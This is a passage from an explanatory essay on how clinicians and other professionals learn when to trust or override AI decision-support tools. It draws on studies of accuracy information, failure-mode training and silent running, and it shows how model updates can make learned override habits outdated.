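Professionals seem to gain little from being told how good a system is. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026), in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, gave trainee family doctors different information about an AI that helped them diagnose skin lesions. Those who heard that the AI performed well were more confident, but the information changed neither how often trainees switched diagnosis nor how often they were right. General training may not be enough either. The newsletter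 AI-Rx describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were right 73.3% of the time after seeing erroneous AI advice, compared with 84.9% in a control group. This account is second-hand, and advising people to verify everything is different from teaching them where one system fails.

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes early work with Allegheny hotline staff on training materials for the screening tool. Old cases would be especially useful in this training, because screeners could study cases from three years ago whose outcomes the county already knows.

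A hospital can collect such cases through silent running, in which the system scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. The alerts then can't change what happens to patients, and the hospital can follow those who set off no alert as well as those who did. The hospital also records what staff decided without the system's help, which Mozannar's algorithms need. The outcomes still reflect the usual treatment, so silent running alone would not have exposed the pneumonia model's problem with asthma patients.

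Some evidence suggests that professionals apply what they learn to new patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the share of visits that the tool first rated red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw its ratings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. But these clinicians still had the tool, and they were learning to avoid their own mistakes rather than the tool's. The experiments that taught people about a system's mistakes were much shorter. Mozannar's first experiment lasted about 20 minutes and Cabrera's about 15, so neither could show whether people would remember the lesson a week later.

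### Unknown failures and outdated lessons

Training can teach people only about failures that someone has already found. Finding them requires past cases with known outcomes that the developers didn't use to train the system, because the system will look better than it is on cases it was trained on. The records also have to contain whatever the failures have in common. If a hospital doesn't record which patients take heart-slowing drugs, neither an algorithm nor a careful doctor can group cases by whether the patient takes them.

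Cabrera and colleagues see behaviour descriptions as a way for people to work with an imperfect system until its failures can be fixed. They argue that fixing a failure, instead of training people to work around it, may need data that are expensive or hard to get, and that repairing one fault in a neural network can cause others.

Developers replace their systems, and each version can fail on different cases. In the same set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types worth warning people about for GPT-3.5 and only one for GPT-4o, a later model. Someone who had learned the GPT-3.5 list would avoid the newer model on problems it could mostly solve.

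The harm can go beyond a missed opportunity. Suppose a nurse is right about 90% of patients on heart-slowing drugs and a system is right about 80%. If she has learned to override the system for these patients, she prevents ten errors in every hundred. If an update then raises the system's accuracy for them to 95%, the same habit adds five errors in every hundred. She has no reason to change it until somebody tests the new version on those patients and tells her the result.
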